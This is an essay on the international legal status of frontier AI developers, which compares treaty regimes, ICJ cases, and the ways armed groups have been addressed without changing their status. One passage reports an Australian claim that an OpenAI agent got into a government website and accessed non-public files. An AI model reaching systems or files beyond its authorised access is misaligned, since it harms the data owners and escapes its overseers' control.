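# The Legal Status of Private AI Developers in the International Governance of AI Safety

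## What legal status means and why it matters for AI companies

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, but states make international law and address most of it to one another. This makes the legal status of AI developers a problem. An intergovernmental body concerned with the safety of advanced AI has to decide whether it may tell companies such as OpenAI or Google what it expects of them, and whether doing so gives them a new status in international law.

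The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. International lawyers call them non-State actors, a term for any participant in international affairs that is neither a State nor a body made up of States, from charities to armed groups.

### Legal persons at home and abroad

A company is a legal person under the law of the country that registers it. It can own property, make contracts, sue, pay tax and stand trial for crimes, and in the United States it also has some constitutional protections. A national legal system creates these rights and duties for national purposes, and the company itself exists only because of a national register. Alvarez (2011) observes in *Are Corporations “Subjects” of International Law?* that a natural person, by contrast, has at least some rights under international law without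 any national recognition, even when stateless.

International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights or duties directly under international law. An entity has it only to the extent that international law, which States make by treaty and practice, provides for it. Registering a company in Delaware or Beijing therefore does not by itself determine the company's status under international law.

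Arguments about companies often confuse four relations that a company can have to international law. In the simplest, the company is an addressee, meaning that a text is directed at it, whether or not the text binds it. The preamble of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) addresses "every individual and every organ of society", which the American international lawyer Louis Henkin read as including every company. A company is bound when it has duties whose breach has legal consequences, as the Anglo-Persian Oil Company had to Persia under the oil concession it signed in 1933. A company is heard when a forum lets it speak, as the UN Security Council did when it invited AI companies to brief it. A company has standing when it can bring a claim before an international court, tribunal or complaints body, as foreign investors can against States under many investment treaties.

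A company can have any one of these without the others. An executive who briefs a UN organ takes on no duty and gains no right to sue by speaking. The executive may not even have a right to return, because an invitation alone does not give participation status, which is a formal right to attend, speak or vote in an international body. Participation status does not necessarily bring personality or standing either.

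International organisations now commonly give private actors some form of access. Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, cites an estimate that 56 percent did so in 1990 and more than 90 percent did two decades later. The estimate groups companies with foundations and non-governmental organisations and counts even minimal access, so we can infer little from it about how many companies have a vote in any organisation. Daugirdas expects developments in AI to accelerate the trend but denies that companies are becoming the new sovereigns. She argues that States still decide which private actors to admit and keep real, not just formal, control.

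Treaties mostly regulate companies indirectly, through national law. James Crawford, a leading authority on State responsibility, made this point in a debate with Alvarez, reported in Opinio Juris' *Crawford and Alvarez on Non-State Responsibility in International Law* (2006). He noted that even recent agreements such as the Terrorist Financing Convention assign responsibility directly to individuals but leave each State to impose equivalent requirements on its corporations. A bank that breaks those requirements therefore violates its own country's statute, while a State that never passes such a statute breaches the treaty.

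### How an entity acquires personality

The leading authority on legal personality concerns the UN rather than companies. In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, whether the UN could bring an international claim against a government responsible for injury to one of its agents. A State undoubtedly could bring such a claim, but the UN Charter did not say whether the UN could.

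In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice defined the capacity to bring an international claim as the ability to use the customary methods for making and settling one: protest, a request for an enquiry, negotiation, and submission to an arbitral tribunal or to the Court where its Statute allows. Whether the UN had that capacity depended on whether it had personality, by which the Court meant rights of its own that its members had to respect. The Court noted that the members had given the UN organs and special tasks, promised it every assistance, and agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. It reasoned that the UN could not do its work if every claim needed the joint action of "fifty-eight or more Foreign Offices", and that the members must therefore have given it the capacity to claim.

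The International Court of Justice's summary records a unanimous answer on damage to the UN itself and a vote of eleven to four on damage to the victim. It also records that the UN's personality holds against non-member States, and that the organisation is "certainly not a super-state".

Two passages of the opinion have different implications for companies. Under the first, a legal system can have subjects of different kinds, some with wider rights than others, depending on what the community needs. On this view, legal personality comes in degrees, and nothing in the passage excludes companies. Under the second, a State has the totality of international rights and duties, whereas the extent of an organisation's rights and duties depends on its purposes and functions, as stated or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice. States wrote the UN's founding document, but a frontier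 developer's is a corporate charter, and no group of States has given the developer functions to perform on their behalf.

The opinion also shows that legal personality does not guarantee standing in a given forum. The International Court of Justice found that the UN has the capacity to bring claims, but the UN still cannot sue a State there because the Court's Statute admits only States as parties to contentious cases. The Court also noted that even a claim between States cannot go to a tribunal without the consent of the States concerned.

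### Why a State's contract with a company is not a treaty

In a dispute over Iranian oil, the Court rejected a version of the idea that a company gains international status by dealing directly with governments.

In November 1932 Iran decided to cancel the concession of a British company, Anglo-Persian Oil. The United Kingdom took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The company and the Iranian government negotiated a new concession with the Council mediating, and signed it in Tehran on 29 April 1933. After the Iranian parliament ratified it, the League's rapporteur put the text before the Council and declared the dispute between the two governments settled. In 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry, and the United Kingdom sued Iran.

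The case depended on whether the Court had jurisdiction. Iran had accepted the Court's authority only for disputes over treaties or conventions it entered into after September 1932, when it ratified its declaration of acceptance, so the British government needed a later treaty. It tried to rely on Iran's later treaties with other States through the most-favoured-nation clauses in its own treaties with Iran, which promised Britain treatment as good as any other State received. But the British treaties dated from 1857 and 1903, too early to count. Britain also argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments.

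In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the majority of the International Court of Justice rejected this argument. The concession was "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". The United Kingdom was not a party to it and had no duties to Iran under it, so Iran could not demand from the British government what the company owed. The League's part in the negotiations did not change this, because the United Kingdom had merely exercised diplomatic protection, in which a State takes up the grievance of one of its nationals against another State. The Court found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not rule on whether the nationalisation was lawful.

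The company thus appeared before the League and the Court only as the subject of somebody else's claim. The same reasoning would apply to a frontier developer that agreed with a government to submit its models for safety testing. The agreement might bind both sides under its governing law, but it would not be a treaty, even if an international body had brokered it and kept a copy on file. A third State that relied on the tests would have no rights under it. The Court decided only that a contract does not by itself give a company international rights or duties. It left open whether States could do so by treaty.

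### Subjects or participants

Scholars have long disagreed about whether companies are already "subjects" of international law, and much of the debate took place in American courts. In a New York suit, the Presbyterian Church of Sudan accused Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company, of complicity in atrocities in Sudan. Crawford and the British lawyer Christopher Greenwood gave expert evidence that, outside American decisions under one unusual statute, courts had generally not held companies liable under international law, and that companies were therefore not its subjects. Ralph Steinhardt, an expert for the other side, called it implausible that the law would shield a company that traded in slaves or supplied poison gas for genocide. The judge rejected Crawford and Greenwood's argument in 2003.

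The plaintiffs eventually lost for lack of proof. Alvarez notes a weakness in the reasoning that had let them proceed: nearly all the precedents imposed duties on States or criminal liability on individuals, and none of that liability fell on a company as such. Since he wrote, the US Supreme Court has also barred suits against foreign companies under the same statute, in *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018).

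Andrew Clapham, a human rights lawyer in Geneva, made the most developed case for treating companies as bearers of duties. The *Sunday Times* can hold rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, and Clapham argued in 2006 that if it has enough personality for that, it might surely have enough for duties under human rights law. He preferred to speak of limited personality, and of capacity rather than what he called "the mysteries of subjectivity". In *Extending international criminal law beyond the individual* (2008), he argued that companies and armed opposition groups both have international obligations, and that the scope of each one's obligations depends on its capacity. He conceded that there may be no international court to hear a complaint against them, but held that the obligations still matter where national courts have jurisdiction over violations of international law.

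States have given newspapers a right to complain under one treaty, but it does not follow that they have imposed duties on newspapers under another. Opinio Juris reported that Crawford doubted non-State actors could, or even should, fall under a scheme of responsibility like the one for States. But the orthodox view also has a difficulty. Its proponents count international organisations as subjects of international law because States have given them certain capacities, yet they exclude companies, which States have also given some capacities, including the capacity to claim. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International Legal Personality of Corporations* argued during the Jesner litigation that investment law already treats the company as an international person separate from its shareholders.

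Rosalyn Higgins, later President of the International Court of Justice, thought it was a mistake to classify actors as subjects or objects of international law. She wrote in 1994 that lawyers had built "an intellectual prison of our own choosing" and then declared it unalterable. She proposed speaking instead of participants, including individuals, States, international organisations and multinational companies. Daugirdas (2023), in *Rosalyn Higgins on International Organizations and International Law*, places her close to the New Haven School, which treats law as a continuing process of decision and not only as a body of rules. Her proposal fits this view, because treating law as a process naturally raises the question of who takes part and how.

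Alvarez finds "participants" the more accurate word, mainly for a practical reason. Campaigners who want companies to be international persons are thinking of duties, but personality may also bring rights. He cites *Citizens United* (2010), in which the US Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending after treating companies as speakers on a par with individuals. He fears a similar result in investment arbitration, where tribunals might borrow from human rights law and hold that a State must protect a foreign company from disruptive protesters or union organisers, as it must protect a person from violence. He accepts that companies have international responsibilities, but he would establish them rule by rule, from specific treaties or from principles common to national legal systems, instead of asking whether companies are international persons.

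This seems the sounder course for frontier developers. A developer with general legal personality could try to use it against a regulator, and an international body that only wants to state what it expects need not wait for the dispute over the label to be settled. Crawford's position does not prevent the body from doing so, because a text that creates no duties does not require anyone capable of bearing them. The label starts to matter when someone tries to derive from it a duty or a right that States have not agreed to.

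### Texts that matter without binding

In this setting, an expectation is a stated standard of conduct, and breaching it does not by itself break the law. Expectations usually appear in soft law, which consists of written international standards that are not legally binding, such as declarations, codes and guidelines.

Soft law can still have legal effects. The terms of a guideline become binding if a legislature copies them into a statute or a customer writes them into a contract. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look to a published code to see what careful companies do. The rules in a declaration may also become customary international law if states consistently follow them out of a sense of legal obligation.

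When the New York judge allowed the Talisman suit to proceed, he drew on Henkin's reading of the preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Alvarez objects that Henkin was interpreting only the preamble, that the States behind the Declaration had not meant it to bind, and that the same court accepted that some of the rights in it are not customary law. The Declaration created no duty for any company, yet 55 years after the General Assembly adopted it, it was helping to support the case for corporate liability. Drafters of a non-binding text for AI developers likewise cannot be sure how a court will later use it.

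### A few companies and two home States

Nearly all frontier development takes place in a handful of companies. Five are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and their closest competitors, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are Chinese. Companies elsewhere also train general-purpose models, the best known being Mistral in France, but they have generally trailed the leaders. A developer's home State is the State where it is incorporated or has its main operations, and that State can regulate it directly. The United States and China, two of the UN's 193 member States, are the home States for almost all frontier development.

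Most governments have difficulty regulating frontier AI developers, even though the companies are easy to find. A State without a frontier developer can regulate what companies sell on its territory, but it has little control over how they train a model in California or Hangzhou. To influence that training, it has to work through the US or Chinese government or through the companies themselves.

There are four broad positions on how international bodies should deal with private AI developers. The most traditional is to work through the home State, which takes on international commitments and turns them into law for its own developers. International bodies could instead address developers directly in non-binding texts that state expectations without changing anyone's legal status. A more ambitious option is to bind developers themselves, by contract or under a treaty that imposes duties on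 them. Finally, States could give developers a formal right to attend, speak or even vote in the institutions that set the standards.

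## Reaching developers through their home States

Under the traditional position, an international rule on testing whether AI models can help make biological weapons would bind OpenAI only as part of American law, and DeepSeek only as part of Chinese law.

AI diplomacy already works largely through States. For *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) drew on public documents and his own attendance at UN and other meetings up to mid-2025. He found that companies take part in many of these forums, but States still set the agenda, negotiate the commitments and carry them out.

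### The case for leaving companies to governments

This position rests partly on democratic accountability. An elected government that regulates a developer answers to voters, a legislature and courts. An international secretariat that settled safety terms with a developer would answer to none of these directly, and the developer answers mainly to its board and investors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. He said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments must shape them, The Indian Express reported. The argument has less force in China, where the government faces no competitive elections.

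The second ground, the power to enforce, applies in both countries. A State can search a developer's office, seize its servers, revoke its licence and imprison its executives. A UN agency has none of these powers and could do little more than publish a complaint if a developer ignored it.

The traditional position also gives companies no new status. A developer gains no right under international law by obeying a national statute, so Alvarez's worry that personality would bring companies rights as well as duties does not apply.

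In September 2026 the US government put forward its own version of this position. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated this to the Security Council the next day and ruled out "a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that he said Americans' elected representatives would regulate on their behalf and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people." He accepted international dialogue but wanted it to focus on sharing best practices so that each country could build its own capacity.

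Kratsios had already rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February, objecting to "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. But Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the government was still talking to allies about coordinated responses to certain security threats, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported.

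UN officials accept that regulation belongs to States. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for technology, answered an earlier American attack in September 2025 by saying that regulation stays "in sovereign jurisdictions". The disagreement is about whether States should have obligations to one another in how they regulate. In the traditional view they should, and they meet these obligations through national law. The United States also leaves regulation to national law but rejects such obligations.

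### How a treaty duty reaches a company

British chemical plants provide a complete working example. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and covers the civilian industry that could make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, begins its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) by stating that each State Party must declare the relevant chemicals and facilities every year. The United Kingdom must make these declarations, although companies hold most of the information.

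Parliament therefore passed the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which requires anyone who works with certain toxic chemicals to give information to the government and admit OPCW inspectors. A unit in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero collects the information from about 350 organisations a year and sends it to the OPCW, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Anyone who wants to make or keep the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, also needs a licence. Eleven organisations received one in 2025, but only two were allowed to make the chemicals. The licences help keep the country's total below the treaty's limit of one tonne.

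OPCW inspectors then check the declarations on site. They made five visits to Britain in 2025, three of them to producers of ordinary organic chemicals and two to the government laboratory at Porton Down. The department counts 227 inspections since 1997, of which 149 were in categories that cover mainly commercial production. Sixty-six organisations declared large-scale organic chemical production in 2025, so the OPCW did not visit most of them that year.

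A company that withholds information or makes a nerve agent without a licence commits an offence under British law, and British courts punish it. The OPCW has no power to fine the company. If the United Kingdom had never passed the Act, or if it turned the inspectors away, it would itself breach the treaty. The OPCW's members can respond to a breach by restricting a State's rights in the organisation, as they did in 2021 when they suspended Syria's right to vote.

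The law of State responsibility requires a State that breaches international law to stop the breach and repair the harm. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001. Under them, a company's conduct does not normally count as the State's own unless the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the State's instructions or under its direction or control. Otherwise, the State is responsible only for its own failures, such as not passing or enforcing a law.

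### Five designs

Existing regimes differ in how much they demand of the home State and in who checks its work.

| Regime | What the State must do about private actors | Who checks the State |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | Authorise and continually supervise them, and bear responsibility for their activities | Other States; no inspectorate |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Prohibit weapons work, declare civilian activity, admit inspectors | OPCW inspectors |
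| Security Council resolution 1540 | Pass and enforce laws against their acquiring weapons of mass destruction | A Council committee that reviews reports |
| Council of Europe AI convention | "Address" the risks they create, by means it chooses | A conference of the parties that reviews reports |
| Financial Stability Board's list of banks | Apply extra capital and supervision to the named banks (not legally binding) | Peer review among regulators |

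The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 imposes the heaviest responsibility on States. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to let companies operate there too. Under the compromise, companies could operate under their State's "authorization and continuing supervision", and the State would bear international responsibility for their activities. On the usual reading, a State cannot avoid this responsibility by proving that it supervised carefully.

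National licensing did not stop the American start-up Swarm Technologies from launching four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket in 2018. The US communications regulator had refused to authorise them because it feared they would be too small to track. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the case, but by then the satellites were in orbit. A rule like Article VI for AI would make the United States responsible to other countries for OpenAI's agents. This would give the US government a strong reason to supervise them, but also to refuse to sign. States accepted Article VI when governments carried out almost all space activity, so it added little to their existing responsibilities. A government that accepted such a rule for AI today would take on responsibility for a large existing private industry.

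The chemical weapons regime goes furthest in letting outsiders into private premises. The OPCW long planned 241 inspections a year worldwide at sites doing permitted work, but reduced the number to 200 for 2024 and 2025. But the United States' implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and does not allow samples to leave the country for analysis. The United States would probably insist on similar exceptions for a frontier model, since a thief can copy the whole model as a file.

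Resolution 1540 shows how quickly States can acquire such duties. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004, after investigators exposed the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology. It bound every UN member at once, without ratification. Each State must have effective laws that stop non-State actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must control the related materials. Many governments have had trouble complying, and work to implement the resolution was still under way in 2025, 21 years after its adoption. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) lists among that year's contributions a workshop on chemical security legislation for Central Asia and training for customs instructors in the Caribbean. A similar resolution on AI would face a more basic obstacle, because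 the United States and China can each veto it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention already exists, but it requires much less. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI risks, and notes that it does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, each State must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". The convention also exempts national security activities and most research on systems not yet available for use, so it barely applies to the training of a frontier model.

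The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, but signing does not oblige a State to ratify. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. By the end of 2025 it had not reached that number, and China had not signed it.

The Financial Stability Board is not based on a treaty. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and every year it names the banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. The 2025 list had 29, with JPMorgan Chase in the highest occupied category. The category determines how much extra capital a bank should hold, from 1 to 3.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The list does not bind JPMorgan, but the Federal Reserve, its home supervisor, makes the requirement binding through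 its own rules, which can be stricter than the international minimum.

This seems the easiest of the five designs to copy for frontier developers. An international body could list developers that meet published criteria, such as the computing power they use for training, and ask their home regulators to require extra testing. It would not have to give the companies any status or impose any new treaty duty on the States. But the banks on the list already had powerful supervisors, while no American agency has comparable authority over frontier models. Even strong supervision can fail, as it did with Credit Suisse, which was on the list when it collapsed in 2023.

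### Whether States already owe due diligence

A new treaty may be unnecessary if existing law already requires States to supervise their developers. Under the duty of due diligence, a State must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to others from activity under its control. In 1941, an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for damage in Washington State caused by fumes from a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice said that a State must both adopt rules and enforce them against private operators. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court said that a State may be responsible for failing to regulate private emissions.

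Druzin and his co-authors extend the idea to the risk of human extinction. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges States to regulate AI. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible. Their argument therefore requires only that experts cannot rule out a catastrophe, not that one is likely, and they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

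The argument is weakest against China and the United States, the two States that matter most. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend towards the principle becoming customary law. China has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life. The United States has ratified it but has long maintained that it owes the treaty's duties only to people within its own territory.

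The older duty to prevent cross-border harm does not depend on human rights law, so it offers a firmer legal basis. But the leading cases concern pollution and other physical dangers, and it is uncertain how far the duty covers software. In 2021, the US government said in a UN process on cyber security that it had not identified the State practice needed to establish due diligence as a general obligation.

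If the duty does apply to AI, it requires reasonable effort, so an accident would not by itself prove a breach. A tribunal would ask what the State knew, what it was able to do, and what a careful government would have done in its place. The State's knowledge is becoming easier to prove. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Security Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Kratsios spoke at the same meeting, so the US government would find it hard to claim later that it had not been warned.

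A State would find it much harder to prove what a careful government would have done. Regulators have not agreed which tests a model should pass before release, or who should run them. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina proved that Uruguay had failed to notify it properly, but not that Uruguay had failed to prevent pollution. A State complaining about AI might likewise have more success alleging a breach of a procedural duty, such as a duty to assess a risk or to warn a neighbour.

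The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. For a claim against the United States to succeed, Australia would first have to show that the harm was serious enough, and reading some files might not be. It would then have to show that the US government knew, or should have known, that such agents could do this, and that it failed to take a reasonable step that would probably have prevented it. The US government could cite the measures that Kratsios listed at the Security Council, which MeriTalk reported, including work with developers on testing new models.

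Much of the evidence would be in OpenAI's records. International law makes some allowance for claimants who cannot get direct evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice let a State rely on indirect evidence when its opponent had exclusive control of the territory where the events took place, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. But in *Pulp Mills* the Court held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof, so a State that fears a future catastrophe would still have to prove its case.

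Australia, as the injured State, could make the claim. If States owe the duty to the international community as a whole, as the Court said of their duties to protect the climate, other States could also demand that the United States comply. But none of them could readily take the matter to the Court, because the United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986 and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it generally. An injured individual would fare no better at the UN Human Rights Committee, because neither country accepts individual complaints there.

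The claimants could then only protest, negotiate or take proportionate countermeasures. The General Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, and neither home State could veto the request. An opinion would not bind either State, but it could settle whether the duty exists and what it requires. Under current law, there is a good case for a duty to take reasonable steps against serious and foreseeable cross-border harm, but a much weaker case that every home State must already license the training of frontier models.

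### Certifying States instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for putting the traditional view into practice. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify States rather than developers, leaving each developer to its home regulator. The organization would agree minimum standards with national regulators, then examine whether each State had written them into law and could enforce them.

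Under one version of the standards, a State would require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to operate as a company training large models, and another for each model above a threshold of computing power. The proposed threshold was 10^24 operations, to be adjusted regularly, and frontier models have since far exceeded that figure. Large data centres would also need a licence, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Before training a model, a developer would tell its regulator what data, hardware and training procedure it planned to use. A small State without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it, but would still impose any penalties itself.

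Participating States would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified State, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to it. In the stronger version, a State would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. The restrictions would then apply to violators automatically unless governments acted to stop them. Normally, governments must find the political will to punish a violator, and each has a reason to leave the job to others.

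The model comes partly from aviation. The UN's civil aviation agency audits how States oversee their airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses countries against the agency's standards and restricts airlines from those that fall short. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until the FAA restored the rating in 2023. By then Mexico had changed its aviation law. Similarly, in shipping, ports can detain or turn away ships from States that fail to comply.

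Trager and colleagues leave inspection to the home State because international inspectors might learn how to build a frontier model and take that knowledge back to their own countries. They admit that this solves only part of the problem, because the organisation may need some of the same secret knowledge to write good standards.

They also presume that the leading AI States have already begun to regulate, and they warn that if a few key markets left the strong version, others could follow one after another. In aviation the largest market enforces the rules against smaller countries, whereas in AI the smaller countries might have to enforce them against the largest by shutting out American models that their own companies use every day. A coalition that included the European Union and other large economies could make exclusion expensive for a developer, but it would have to bear some of the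 cost itself.

### A home State that will not regulate

The main objection to the traditional position is that it depends on the home State's willingness to act. All five designs, and certification, need a national authority that will apply the rules. Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulations, and in September 2026 he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). His administration therefore tells other countries that regulation should be national while opposing much of it at home. Earlier that month, US officials and the heads of AI companies had also asked the G20 not to regulate AI, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*.

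Kratsios's advice that each government should regulate for its own people also does little about harm that crosses borders. French law cannot stop someone abroad from designing a pathogen with an American model and releasing it there. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* made a similar criticism of an earlier UN speech by Kratsios, pointing out that Americans are also exposed to bioweapons made overseas. China is more open to international oversight, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that its government does not oppose such oversight within the UN. But Chinese regulators have no authority over training in California.

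Defenders of the traditional position can reply that an American developer that made promises directly to an international body would still be subject to American law, and that Congress or a regulator could forbid it to keep them. The other routes may therefore work only if the home State at least tolerates them. A government can also change its policy more easily than an international body can acquire police and courts. American policy has already changed once, when Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Biden had issued in 2023.

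A president's refusal does not determine everything that happens in the country. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and international law treats the acts of a federal State's component units as acts of the State itself. The administration's talks with allies about particular security threats also suggest that it might accept narrow duties, such as warning other governments about a dangerous incident, while rejecting any general scheme.

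This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to do without the home State. But it depends on a change in US policy, and developers will keep training more capable models in the meantime. An international body can also state publicly what it expects of the companies even if their government refuses to regulate them. The Financial Stability Board already names individual banks without giving them any international status.

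## Addressing non-State actors without changing their status

Armed groups are a much harder case than banks that an international body has put on a list, because armed groups may try to replace a government. A government fighting a rebellion usually regards the rebels as criminals and resists anything that might make them look like a rival government. Even so, States have written binding rules for armed groups, the UN Security Council has made demands of them, and UN officials have signed written commitments with them, all while insisting that none of this amounts to recognition.

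The legal argument starts from the difference between addressing an entity and recognising it. Recognition is a State's decision to accept an entity's status, for example as the government of a country. Addressing an entity requires no such decision. The Security Council can tell a militia to release the children in its ranks without accepting the militia's claim to govern anyone, just as a judge can order a squatter to leave a house without accepting that he owns it.

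A binding rule goes further than an expectation, because it implies that the actor it binds has some international personality. But personality comes in degrees, so having one duty does not give an actor all the other rights and duties of a State. An expectation creates no legal duty, so it is easier to defend than much of what States and the UN have done with armed groups.

### Common Article 3

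Under the nineteenth-century doctrine of recognition of belligerency, a government could recognise rebels as belligerents, which changed their status and made the laws of war apply between the two sides. *Commentary of 2016, Article 3* (2016), part of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, explains that governments seldom used the doctrine because they did not want to admit that they had a real war at home or to raise the status of an enemy. At a Red Cross conference in 1912, States refused even to discuss in detail two reports on the Red Cross's role in civil wars.

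The Geneva Conventions of 1949 set rules for non-State armed groups without changing their legal status. Article 3, which is the same in all four Conventions, covers armed conflicts that are not between States. It requires "each Party to the conflict", including rebels, to treat captives and civilians humanely and to care for the wounded. It bans murder, torture, hostage-taking and punishment without a fair trial. Its last sentence provides that applying these rules "shall not affect the legal status of the Parties to the conflict".

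That sentence is a savings clause, a statement that a text does not change anyone's legal status or create new legal duties. A government delegation suggested it in 1947, and it stayed in every later draft with little change. Some delegates in 1949 still objected that applying the Conventions to civil wars would appear to make insurgents lawful belligerents. The conference responded by keeping the clause and reducing the rules to a short list, and then adopted the article by 34 votes to 12 with one abstention. In the ICRC's view, States would not have accepted the article, or any other in its place, without the clause.

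The clause leaves a government free to keep fighting the rebels by all lawful means and to put them on trial. A captured soldier from a foreign army normally cannot be punished merely for fighting, but a captured rebel can be, even if he obeyed Article 3 throughout, because the article gives him no right to take up arms.

The clause also covers agreements. Article 3 encourages the parties to a civil war to agree to apply more of the Conventions, as the Colombian government and the FARC guerrillas did in part when they concluded a humanitarian exchange accord in 2001. According to the ICRC, being able to make such agreements does not imply that an armed group has full international legal personality. The qualifier "full" is needed because armed groups must have at least the capacity to hold the duties that Article 3 imposes on them. The clause prevents anyone from inferring anything more from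 those duties.

Armed groups never signed the Conventions, and lawyers disagree about why Article 3 binds them. A common explanation is that a State can accept obligations for everyone under its jurisdiction, including people trying to overthrow it. It is also unclear whether a group is responsible for what its members do, although courts can convict the members themselves of war crimes. The status clause is settled despite these uncertainties. The main changes to the ICRC's reading of Article 3 in its 2025 commentary concern coalitions, support from one party to another, and the treatment of women and marginalised groups (Fortin, 2026, *If it ain’t broke, don’t fix it*).

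### The Security Council's demands in Kosovo

The Security Council can address a non-State actor in a single resolution, without the years of negotiation that the Geneva Conventions took. It did so repeatedly in 1998, when Yugoslav and Serbian forces were fighting ethnic Albanian rebels in the Serbian province of Kosovo. Resolution 1160 called on the leadership of the Kosovo Albanian community to enter a dialogue with Belgrade. Resolution 1199 made four demands of that leadership, including that it pursue its goals only by peaceful means, and resolution 1203 demanded that it comply with both earlier resolutions. In 1999, resolution 1244 put Kosovo under UN administration and demanded that the Kosovo Liberation Army and other armed groups stop all offensive action and demilitarise.

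Kosovo's leaders declared independence in February 2008. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether the declaration complied with international law, and some States argued that Security Council resolution 1244 prohibited it. The Court therefore had to decide whether the resolution bound people who did not represent any UN member.

The ICJ's *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010) notes that it had "not been uncommon" for the Security Council to make demands on actors other than States and intergovernmental organisations. The Court held that one must establish "on a case-by-case basis" whom the Council meant to bind, and that a resolution's language is an important indicator. It took the rest of its test from its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which considered a resolution's terms, the discussions leading to it, the UN Charter articles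 the Council invoked, and any other helpful circumstances.

Resolution 1244 mostly set out what States and UN officials had to do. Its demand on the armed groups concerned fighting and weapons, and, unlike the earlier resolutions, it did not name the political leadership. The ICJ found the language "at best ambiguous" on whether it prohibited a declaration of independence, and concluded that it did not bar the leaders from making one.

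This reasoning assumes that the Council can bind non-State actors, since the Court would otherwise have had no need to ask whether the Council had meant to. The Court did not explain where this power comes from, although the Charter obliges only UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. Boon (2019), in *The UN Security Council and Non-state Actors*, describes the Council's authority to address such actors directly as "not uncontroversial", but observes that the Council regularly exercises it.

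The Court did not treat any of the demands as giving the Kosovo Albanian leadership a new status, nor did it read a duty into vague wording. To bind AI developers, the Council would have to make that intention clear. It could also rule out such a duty by adding a sentence to that effect.

### Signed plans with armed groups

Since 2005, the UN has also asked armed groups to sign detailed commitments about children. Every year the UN Secretary-General reports on six "grave violations" against children in war, including killing, abduction and recruitment, and lists the forces and groups responsible in a public annex. The Security Council asks each listed party to agree an action plan with the UN.

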